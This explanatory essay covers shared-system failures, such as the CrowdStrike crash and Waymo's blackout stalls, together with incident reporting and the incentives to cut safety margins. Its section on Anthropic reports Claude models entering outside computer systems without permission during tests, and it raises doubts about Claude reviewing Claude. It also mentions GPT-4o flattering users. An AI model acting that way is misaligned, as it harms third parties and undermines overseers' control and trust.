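CrowdStrike sells security software that watches companies' computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it released an update for Windows machines to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported.

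CrowdStrike's update relied on 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read memory outside the permitted range and crashed Windows. SecurityWeek reported that CrowdStrike lacked a test that would have caught the mismatch.

Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't received it but did little for those that had already crashed. Many of these couldn't stay running long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reported that about 99% of Windows machines were back online by July 29, ten days after the update.

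Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, which would be less than 2% of Delta's estimate. Delta sued in October 2024, alleging gross negligence, which could defeat the cap. Delta also said it had turned off automatic updates, but this update had reached its computers anyway. CrowdStrike said Delta recovered slowly because it had old systems and refused help. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed most of Delta's claims to proceed.

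Both companies may have a point. Only CrowdStrike could have prevented the crashes, but Delta had chosen the systems it then had to restart, and other airlines recovered sooner.

The outage also led to disputes over insurance. United Airlines says seven insurers paid its claim but one, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that Homesite argues third parties have already fully compensated the airline. The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. On those figures, CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the cost of its mistake.

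### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Cars can also fail together without a software change. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day. By evening, requests were arriving faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road. Waymo eventually suspended the service and brought the cars back in groups.

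The company has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A team that size could quickly fall behind if cars needed help more often. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 800 cars and each request takes one minute to answer. If each car asks for help once an hour, 14 assistants can roughly keep up. If each car asks after every five minutes of driving, all 70 assistants are busy, only about 350 cars are moving at any moment, and about 380 are waiting for a response.

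During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes each, according to data Waymo gave a state regulator, as reported in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it must have counted some cars more than once, because Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the blackout area.

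The city bore much of the burden. Its emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one person spent 53 minutes on hold. Somebody had to retrieve at least 63 cars. SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, since the cars had coped with dark junctions earlier in the day. Waymo could have hired more staff, programmed the cars to ask for less help, or suspended the service sooner. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff handling each car separately might have struggled to clear the jam.

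Baidu's robotaxis had a similar failure in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, but this time police blamed a "system failure". At least 100 cars stopped, according to Reuters (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway, but no injuries.

### An outage at OpenAI

At 1:59 a.m. California time on July 25, 2026, some users of ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's API began getting errors. OpenAI had made a configuration change that was incompatible with an internal service, so the service could not retrieve the data it needed to log users in. OpenAI (2026) says engineers reversed the change by about 2:50. But a bug kept the company's deployment system from blocking the faulty configuration, and at 4:24 the system automatically installed it again. Engineers reversed it a second time, and all services had recovered by 4:58.

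An outage affecting ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's APIs was the company's fourth disruption in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). Two days earlier, an infrastructure provider had accidentally removed network routes during maintenance. After engineers restored the connection, the provider's automatic defences against malicious traffic started dropping OpenAI's traffic too (OpenAI, 2026).

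OpenAI lost some business and goodwill, but its customers bore the losses from work they couldn't do. The two interruptions on July 25 lasted 85 minutes in total. If the travel agency that pays $6,000 a year for its chatbot got a refund for that time, it would receive 97 cents, far less than it could lose from one missed booking.

An outage is obvious, but a bad update that leaves the service running, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, can reach just as many people before anyone realises something is wrong.

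### Defences and who would pay for them

Developers and operators can make these failures rarer or smaller in several ways, but the company that would pay for a defence often isn't the one that would benefit.

| Defence | Main cost | Who has reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Most units get safety repairs later | Developer, if it bears the cost of bad updates |
| Automatic rollback | Keeping the old version ready, plus an emergency way to install it | Developer, which loses customers during outages |
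| Diverse systems | Building, testing and maintaining more than one system | Customers who can't afford an interruption |
| Local fallback | Extra equipment and training, often for a poorer service | Customers and operators, though bystanders share the benefit |
| Limit on units per service | Duplicate staff and equipment | Few operators, so a regulator may have to require it |

#### Staged release

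With a staged release, a developer sends an update to a few units first and waits for problems. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, if an update stops cars within an hour, trying it on 40 first protects the other 3,960. But if an update causes one crash in every 10,000 days of driving, a week on 40 cars has less than a 3% chance of revealing the fault, while the full fleet would average a crash every two and a half days.

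Delaying an update can be dangerous too. If the update repairs a safety fault, a week's trial on 40 cars leaves the other 3,960 unrepaired for a week. Security companies also have good reason to hurry when attackers have found a new method. CrowdStrike released its faulty update to everyone at once and later promised to release updates of that kind in stages.

Staged release is easier to promise than to apply to every kind of change. In June 2025, a routing mistake at OpenAI caused most requests to one of its main services to fail for 13 minutes. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) promised staged releases for changes to network settings. The faulty configuration of July 2026 also changed routing, and OpenAI again promised to test such changes for longer before they reach all users.

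#### Automatic rollback

Rollback works well unless a fault cuts the connection needed to deliver it. Earlier in June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed. OpenAI said full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because engineers had no emergency tool for quickly reconnecting the servers. CrowdStrike's customers had the same difficulty with computers that wouldn't start. A developer therefore needs a repair method that doesn't depend on the system being repaired, and has to test that method even though it may go unused for years.

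#### Diverse systems

CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected, so a company with a mix of systems could keep some of them working.

Suppose the fleet of 4,000 cars uses two unrelated driving systems, each controlling half the cars and each with a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of failing completely. The expected number of breakdowns is still 4 a day, but the standard deviation falls from 126 to 89. Large failures happen about twice as often and strand 2,000 cars instead of 4,000. The chance of losing the whole fleet on any given day falls to one in a million.

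The systems also have to be equally reliable. If the alternative fails three times as often, giving it half the cars doubles expected breakdowns from 4 to 8 a day.

Buying from two companies doesn't guarantee independence either. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems for the same 93 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Duke University's *AI* (2026) status page recorded problems with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's services that morning. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause.

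ITPro reported speculation that users leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. Whether or not that happened, a backup can fail this way if thousands of businesses choose the same one. To be sure of having capacity, a deployer would have to pay to reserve it.

#### Local fallback

A local fallback lets a unit keep working, or at least stop safely, when it loses contact with the central service. For the travel agency, this could be a web page with a phone number. A hospital might need paper forms and staff who have practised using them.

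For a robotaxi, it means handling a junction without help when the traffic lights are out. After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross these junctions "more decisively". This should prevent some queues, but remote confirmation was a precaution, and removing it could cause collisions if the cars handle these junctions less well than Waymo believes. Programming a car to wait where it won't block the road would be less risky, though not every street has such a place.

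#### Limits on how many units share a service

A regulator could cap the number of cars that depend on one control room. Suppose a fleet keeps 64 remote assistants busy on average, and the operator wants enough staff to handle all but the rarest ordinary surges. The operator would need about 88 people in one control room but about 136 across eight rooms, or 17 in each, because staff in a quiet room couldn't help a busy one.

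Giving each city a separate room limits the damage if one loses power, but it would make a blackout like San Francisco's worse, because that city's room would be overwhelmed while the others had little to do. A better rule might require separate equipment but let staff help other cities.

Koopman and another expert, Missy Cummings, want operators to face extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). This makes sense because the danger of a shared failure grows with the fleet. Operators also have too little reason to prepare for such a failure on their own, since they don't normally pay for the harm caused by delayed ambulances. A permit could require an operator to show, in a drill, that it can clear several hundred cars within an hour.

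### When many firms rely on the same model

Separate companies can create a similar risk by using the same AI model to make decisions. Suppose ten lenders assess the same 1,000 creditworthy applicants and each wrongly rejects 10% of them, for a total of 1,000 wrong rejections. If the lenders' errors are independent, almost nobody is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model in the same way, all ten reject the same 100 people.

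Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can leave society worse off even if the shared algorithm is better than anything each firm could use alone, as *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) recounts. In hiring, for example, a firm gains by switching to a more accurate algorithm, but if its competitors use the same one, they all overlook the same good candidates. A firm with its own method might have noticed some of them.

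Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

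Markets may correct some of this. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* studied a freight market in which AI models made the shippers' choices. The models agreed very closely at first, but whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part. For instance, a popular carrier can run out of lorries or raise its prices, which pushes shippers towards other carriers. Lending has no similar correction, because being rejected does not make a loan applicant more attractive to lenders.

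In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere. The lending example exaggerates the problem, because ten lenders with ten different methods may still use the same faulty credit report or share the same prejudice. A shared model is also easier to correct. If auditors found why it was rejecting those 100 people, one repair could help them with all ten lenders.

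### When one shared system is still safer

Separately owned machines can be more dangerous than a fleet if their owners neglect them. Suppose 4,000 private cars break down independently, but three times as often as the cars in a fleet of the same size. The private cars average 12 breakdowns a day, compared with 4 for the fleet. If each isolated breakdown costs $10,000, the private cars' breakdowns cost $120,000 a day. The fleet's breakdowns cost less overall unless they average more than $30,000 each, which could happen if they all came at once and blocked emergency services.

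Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the city. If that figure is right, one evening of blocked streets probably doesn't outweigh a reduction that large. But crash statistics don't count a patient harmed by a late ambulance, and a blackout after an earthquake would be much more dangerous than one after a substation fire.

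Separate ownership doesn't make failures independent. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but thousands of separate owners hadn't installed it, so their computers failed together.

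## How incidents are detected, reported and learned from

A patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited already existed when the attack began, but many other faults remain unfixed because nobody has noticed them. A fleet's managers can notice a rare fault much more easily than individual owners can, although what they learn may never reach anyone else.

### A fault that appears once in 10 million miles

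Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 830 years, on average, to meet a fault that appears once in 10 million miles. If the fault appears at random, the chance of meeting it at least once in M miles is:

1 − exp(−M/10,000,000)

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 100 million more than six months earlier. The fleet averaged roughly 556,000 miles a day over those six months, so it drove about as far in half an hour as a private driver does in a year.

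| Miles driven | Time for one private driver | Time for Waymo's fleet | Chance of meeting the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1 year | 31 minutes | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 83 years | 2 days | 10% |
| 10 million | 833 years | 18 days | 63% |
| 30 million | 2,500 years | 54 days | 95% |

A fleet's advantage is that one organisation holds all the records. Together, 4,000 private drivers would also drive 48 million miles a year and meet the fault about five times. But it would happen to five people who don't know each other, and each might blame glare or bad luck.

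A carmaker can get some of the same advantage by collecting data from its customers' cars, though the data may have gaps. Senator Markey's office points out that, by Tesla's own account, poor phone coverage or damaged communications equipment can keep the company from capturing some crashes. The missing crashes may therefore be the worst ones. A robotaxi company with the same gaps in its data would at least notice that a car hadn't returned.

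The same arithmetic applies to cloud-hosted AI. If a fault appears once in 10 million conversations, a travel agency whose chatbot has 50 conversations a day would see it on average once every 550 years, while a developer handling 10 million a day would see it about once a day. But unlike a crash that sets off an airbag, a wrong answer about malaria triggers no automatic signal, so it can sit in the developer's logs without anyone recognising it. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have logs from the copies other people run.

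### What a clean record can prove

If a fleet drives n miles without a particular kind of accident, then by the rule of three, the true rate of that accident is, with 95% confidence, no higher than 3/n per mile. This is because if accidents happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is exp(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3.

Ten million miles without an incident rule out only rates above one per 3.3 million miles. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small.

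The rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for each, so a good record from older versions could hide a fault in the newest one. A fault that appears only in snow won't show up in dry conditions, however many miles the cars drive, and snow is rare in the cities Waymo's comparison covers.

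### From a near miss to a fix

Suppose a robotaxi brakes late at dusk for a man carrying a mattress and stops a foot away from him. Nobody is hurt, and the passenger may not notice. The operator of a well-run fleet would handle the event in five steps.

1. Hard braking makes the car save its sensor data from the seconds before and after.
2. Software ranks the day's recordings by how dangerous they look, and staff review the worst. They also search old recordings for other people carrying large objects.
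3. Engineers replay the scene in simulation. They vary the light, the speed and the size of the mattress to find out when the software fails.
4. They change the software and run it through thousands of earlier scenes to check that it hasn't got worse at something else. Meanwhile, the fleet operator might slow the cars down after sunset.
5. After the update, staff watch whether the problem comes back.

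Replaying a scene in simulation is quick and hurts nobody, but the simulated people may not behave like real ones. Waymo has simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how well Waymo has modelled what the remaining driver would have done.

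The last step, confirming that an update worked, is slow for rare faults. If the mattress problem used to appear once in 10 million miles, Waymo's fleet would have to drive 60 million miles without it, which would take about 108 days, to be 95% confident that the update had at least halved the rate. The company will probably have changed the software again by then.

A private driver who had the same scare could tell a dealer or complain to NHTSA, but would usually have no recording of what the software detected. When several firms share a fleet, the records may also be split between them. The ride service might receive the passenger's complaint while the developer holds the sensor data, so their contract needs to specify who shares what with whom.

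### Whether driverless cars crash less

Three studies find that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers. One is Waymo's own comparison, which it updates regularly. Another is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, and is described in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The third is joint research by Waymo and Swiss Re, which sells insurance to insurers, and is presented in Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024).

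| Study | Driverless miles | What it counts | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
| | | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Crashes people would typically report to police | 68% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 2024 | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% fewer |
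| | | Bodily injury claims | 92% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports it must send to NHTSA. It compares them with police records from the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Its figures imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes at junctions but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes.

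Waymo also adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward, because drivers never report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and it excludes freeways, so it can't show how dangerous the closed-lane incidents were.

The IIHS study is useful mainly because Waymo didn't write it. Its researchers reviewed reports of 736 crashes from several companies and judged only 22% serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. TechSpot noted that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for the other companies, which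 don't publish their mileage.

Swiss Re used liability claims as a rough measure of who was at fault. Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance, according to Human Progress. Compared with human drivers of recent car models only, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Both of Waymo's injury claims were still open, and claims can arrive long after a crash. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims are a very good measure of responsibility, although insurers pay them for many other reasons too.

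An earlier Swiss Re study found no bodily injury claims in 3.8 million miles. At the rate for human drivers in the later study, there would have been only about four claims over that distance, so by the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as three-quarters of the human rate.

All three studies compare software with human drivers, and none compares fleets with individual owners, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from Waymo's driving software and how much from clean sensors, good maintenance and careful choice of streets. A better test would put the same software in privately owned cars, which may become possible if Tesla sells enough Cybercabs and publishes their mileage. Another would compare human taxi fleets with private motorists, but Waymo says there are no public data good enough for that.

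### Harms that crash averages miss

A robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance may harm a patient without hitting anyone. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a low average crash rate isn't enough to call such a car safe. The software often stops the car to avoid a crash when it is unsure what to do, which can lower the crash rate but make an emergency worse. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, although nobody had definitively shown that any of them injured a person.

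Averages also don't show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine driving software that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, total deaths would fall to 50 while pedestrian deaths would rise to 40.

One proposal is to treat safety as a set of limits that a system must meet, only one of which is on overall risk. Another limit might require cars to clear the lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, or to avoid a street where another robotaxi is stuck.

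Enforcing every limit could lead to more deaths. A city that refused the software in the example would protect 20 pedestrians a year, but 70 other people would die. A fleet operator can usually correct a pattern of harm like this without giving up the rest of the benefit, so the limits seem more useful as a reason to demand repairs than as a reason to ban a system that is already saving lives.

Driverless cars still interfere with emergency crews. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers that a car unable to deal safely with emergency crews is "a danger to the general public". Holland & Knight (2026) report that the agency had documented driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car, but not the delays that stopped cars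 cause.

### How aviation shares what it learns

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

In 1976, the US set up a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and hazards. NASA runs it because people are reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, which can take away their licences. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it some other way, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

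Airlines also analyse data from routine flights to find problems that crews didn't report or notice, such as planes coming in too fast at a particular airport. Since 2007, they have pooled much of this information in a programme that now covers nearly all US airline flying. Combining data from 40 airlines may reveal a pattern too rare for any one of them to spot.

After a serious accident, the NTSB investigates. It doesn't write aviation rules or fine anyone, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises an airline. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts to the investigation but can't send their lawyers. A court can't use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though it can use much of the factual material the investigators collect.

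Collecting incident data helps only if someone acts on it. After an airliner and a helicopter collided near Washington in 2025, the NTSB found records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come too close together near the same airport, a pattern the FAA could have found before the crash.

Driverless cars and AI models have no pilot to report a mistake, although their logs can record much of what happened. A confidential reporting system could still help the people who work with them raise problems. For example, a remote assistant might know that requests pile up every Friday night, or an AI engineer might know that a safety test was never finished. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who can investigate driverless-car incidents without assigning blame. American investigators look into only some road crashes, and cloud-hosted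 AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board.

### What the law makes companies report

Reporting laws for driverless cars and AI mostly cover harm that has already happened.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Named manufacturers, developers and operators | Certain crashes with automation on, or on within the previous 30 seconds | Five days if serious; the following month for lesser driverless crashes |
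| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | Developer | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most heavily trained ones | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and some dangerous deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
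| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Incidents broadly similar to California's | 72 hours |

The European duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems will have little effect until the other high-risk rules start, in December 2027 for most uses. A deployer that discovers a serious incident will have to tell the provider immediately, as well as the authorities. Telling the provider matters because a German retailer, for example, may learn that its hiring software is harming applicants long before the provider does.

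According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, individual owners and drivers have no duty to report crashes under the American vehicle order. If a Cybercab hit a cyclist, Tesla would have to report the crash once it learned of it, even from a newspaper. The order places the duty on the companies most likely to have the data, whoever owns the car.

#### What NHTSA cut and what it refused to add

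NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) extended the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes from June 2025. NHTSA had found that its own follow-up often took several days anyway, and that most companies called it immediately about serious cases. Companies also no longer have to report minor damage when another vehicle hits a driverless car.

Companies no longer have to report a crash involving a car with Level 2 driver assistance just because a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports objected to this change. If a car is wrecked but no airbag goes off, the regulator might now never hear of the crash.

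Several groups asked for more information in 2026, including IIHS, which wanted standard mileage figures from every company so that researchers could calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. NHTSA declined to add mileage or near misses to the reports in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The agency uses the reports as an early warning of defects rather than to rate companies, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

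The argument that reporting is too burdensome is reasonable for near misses. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports of driverless crashes a year, at two hours each. If near misses were 100 times as common, writing them up would take more than a million hours a year. Airlines avoid this work by pooling data automatically, and robotaxi companies could do the same.

The argument is much weaker for mileage. Monthly totals from the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report driverless crashes would come to 804 numbers a year, and any competent fleet operator already has its own totals.

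The order also defines a crash as a physical impact, so companies don't have to report blocking an ambulance if nothing gets hit. San Francisco's 74 cases came from its fire department. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would be a good opportunity to add these incidents.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

A regulator that depends on a company's account of a crash may learn only part of what happened. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her too. The robotaxi then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

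Cruise employees met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company's written report to NHTSA also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it first heard about the dragging from another agency, and it didn't receive the full video until October 13.

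On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report. These penalties total about $2.1 million, far less than Cruise lost by taking its cars off the road. General Motors, Cruise's parent company, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

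The crash's lesson for every developer is that a car that has just hit someone shouldn't move until it has located that person. Other companies could learn this from the news, but only once the facts were public. Leaving out facts would have been much harder if investigators directly received the complete recording of any serious crash, as they do with an airliner's flight recorders.

### Anthropic's search through its own tests

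Anthropic's reports in 2026 show that a company can miss an incident even when searching its own records for it. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records. The three incidents spanned six of them, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026), or about one record in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of records. In August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the company found a fourth incident, from January.

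It then searched about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The result is reassuring, but the rule of three doesn't apply, because a search that misses some incidents can't show that there are none. A Claude model reviewing other Claude models might also share their blind spots.

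Anthropic notified the affected organisations and published its findings, which is much better than what Cruise did. But Anthropic also had more freedom over what to say. On the published facts, California's law probably didn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. When the law does apply, a company has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so taking a long time to discover it doesn't breach the deadline.

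All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company. If that company works for several developers, it could repeat the mistake with each of them, much as one confusing approach chart endangered both United and TWA flights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two tendencies of its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier safety documents, but that did not prevent the incidents.

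On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions in tests where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent review. The review will be a useful check, but METR needs Anthropic's cooperation because, unlike the NTSB, it cannot demand evidence.

### What companies could share

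Companies have some good reasons to keep incidents to themselves. Airlines share safety data partly because many of them fly the same aircraft and compete on fares and routes. Robotaxi developers compete on the driving software itself, and a detailed crash report might reveal how it works. NHTSA lets them ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash, which is probably what another developer would most like to read.

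Developers could still share the scene without sharing their software, using a file that describes the dusk, the street, the man and his mattress. Every company could then test its own cars on it. Waymo might reasonably object to sharing voluntarily, because the company with the most miles would find the most scenes and get the least in return. A legal duty to share would address that, and the burden on Waymo would be small compared with the harm of another company's car hitting the man.

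The case for sharing incident reports is simpler among businesses that use the same cloud-hosted model because, like airlines flying the same aircraft, they are exposed to the same faults. If one travel agency reports that the model gives bad malaria advice, the developer can warn the other businesses that use it. The developer has no competitive reason to stay silent, though it may worry about its reputation.

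Privacy is a bigger obstacle for chatbots than for cars. Software can blur a pedestrian's face, but a conversation about a suicidal thought or an employer's misconduct may identify someone even without a name. Anthropic's search largely covered its own testing and training. Searching 481 million customer conversations in the same way would be a serious intrusion, and giving them to a regulator would be worse. Developers can share a reconstructed example and a count of similar cases instead.

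Fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with, because an honest report can help a victim's lawyer. Aviation compromises by protecting some of the analysis while leaving most of the facts available. The same approach would suit fleets. An engineer could write that the braking software was badly designed without a jury seeing that sentence, and an injured pedestrian could still get the video, the sensor data and the software version. Protecting those facts as well would make companies more willing to report, but it would leave the pedestrian unable to prove her case.

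## When operators and developers gain by cutting safety margins

A safety margin is the distance a company keeps from the point where accidents become likely. Maintaining it costs money every day, so a company with an excellent incident record can still be operating close to that point. Economists have measured the temptation to shrink this margin among taxi drivers and airlines, and AI developers face it too.

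### Why a small cut pays

Suppose a fleet operator takes each of its 4,000 robotaxis off the road for one hour a month to inspect the brakes and sensors, losing $30 in fares each time. Dropping the inspections would bring in an extra $1.44 million a year. Suppose it would also raise each car's yearly chance of a serious crash by 1 in 4,000, and each such crash does $2 million of harm.

| | Operator of 4,000 cars | Owner of one car |
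|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from skipping inspections | $1.44 million | $360 worth of time |
| Extra crashes, on average | One a year | One in 4,000 years |
| Expected yearly harm | $2 million | $500 |
| Who is likely to get hurt | Passengers and strangers | The owner, passengers and strangers |

Skipping the inspection is bad for society in both columns. But if the operator pays for only 60% of the harm, it expects to lose $1.2 million, which is $240,000 less than it saves by skipping the inspection.

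The operator also sees the gain long before it sees the harm. The extra fares appear in next month's accounts, while there is a 37% chance that the first year passes without an extra crash. Even when one happens, it is hard to recognise. A fleet that averages 20 serious crashes a year will often have four or five more or fewer by chance, so a year with 21 looks normal. The operator would need roughly 80 years of records to tell an average of 21 from an average of 20.

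Operators can also save money by cutting staff. If a fleet of 4,000 cars keeps one remote assistant on duty for every 20 cars, it has 200 posts to fill around the clock, which takes about 1,000 people. Moving to one assistant for every 25 cars cuts about 200 of those jobs and, at $60,000 each, saves $12 million a year. The saving appears in the budget, but nobody can list the accidents those 200 people would have prevented. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one some months before one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

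A cut that does no visible harm also makes the next one easier to defend. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA kept launching after repeated damage to its booster seals.

A private owner is usually in the car, and so has a strong reason for care that a fleet manager lacks. But fear of injury makes owners more careful about speed and following distance than about upkeep, because a worn brake pad feels much like a good one until the driver has to brake hard. Owners leave about a third of recalled cars unrepaired even when the repair is free. A fleet manager is less likely than an owner to forget an inspection, but more likely to skip one after calculating that it isn't worth doing.

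### Taxi drivers who don't own their cabs

Comparisons between fleets and private owners usually confuse the effect of ownership with the effects of vehicles, roads and skill. A comparison of New York's yellow taxi drivers avoids much of this problem, because those who owned their cabs and those who leased them did the same job in the same city under the same regulator.

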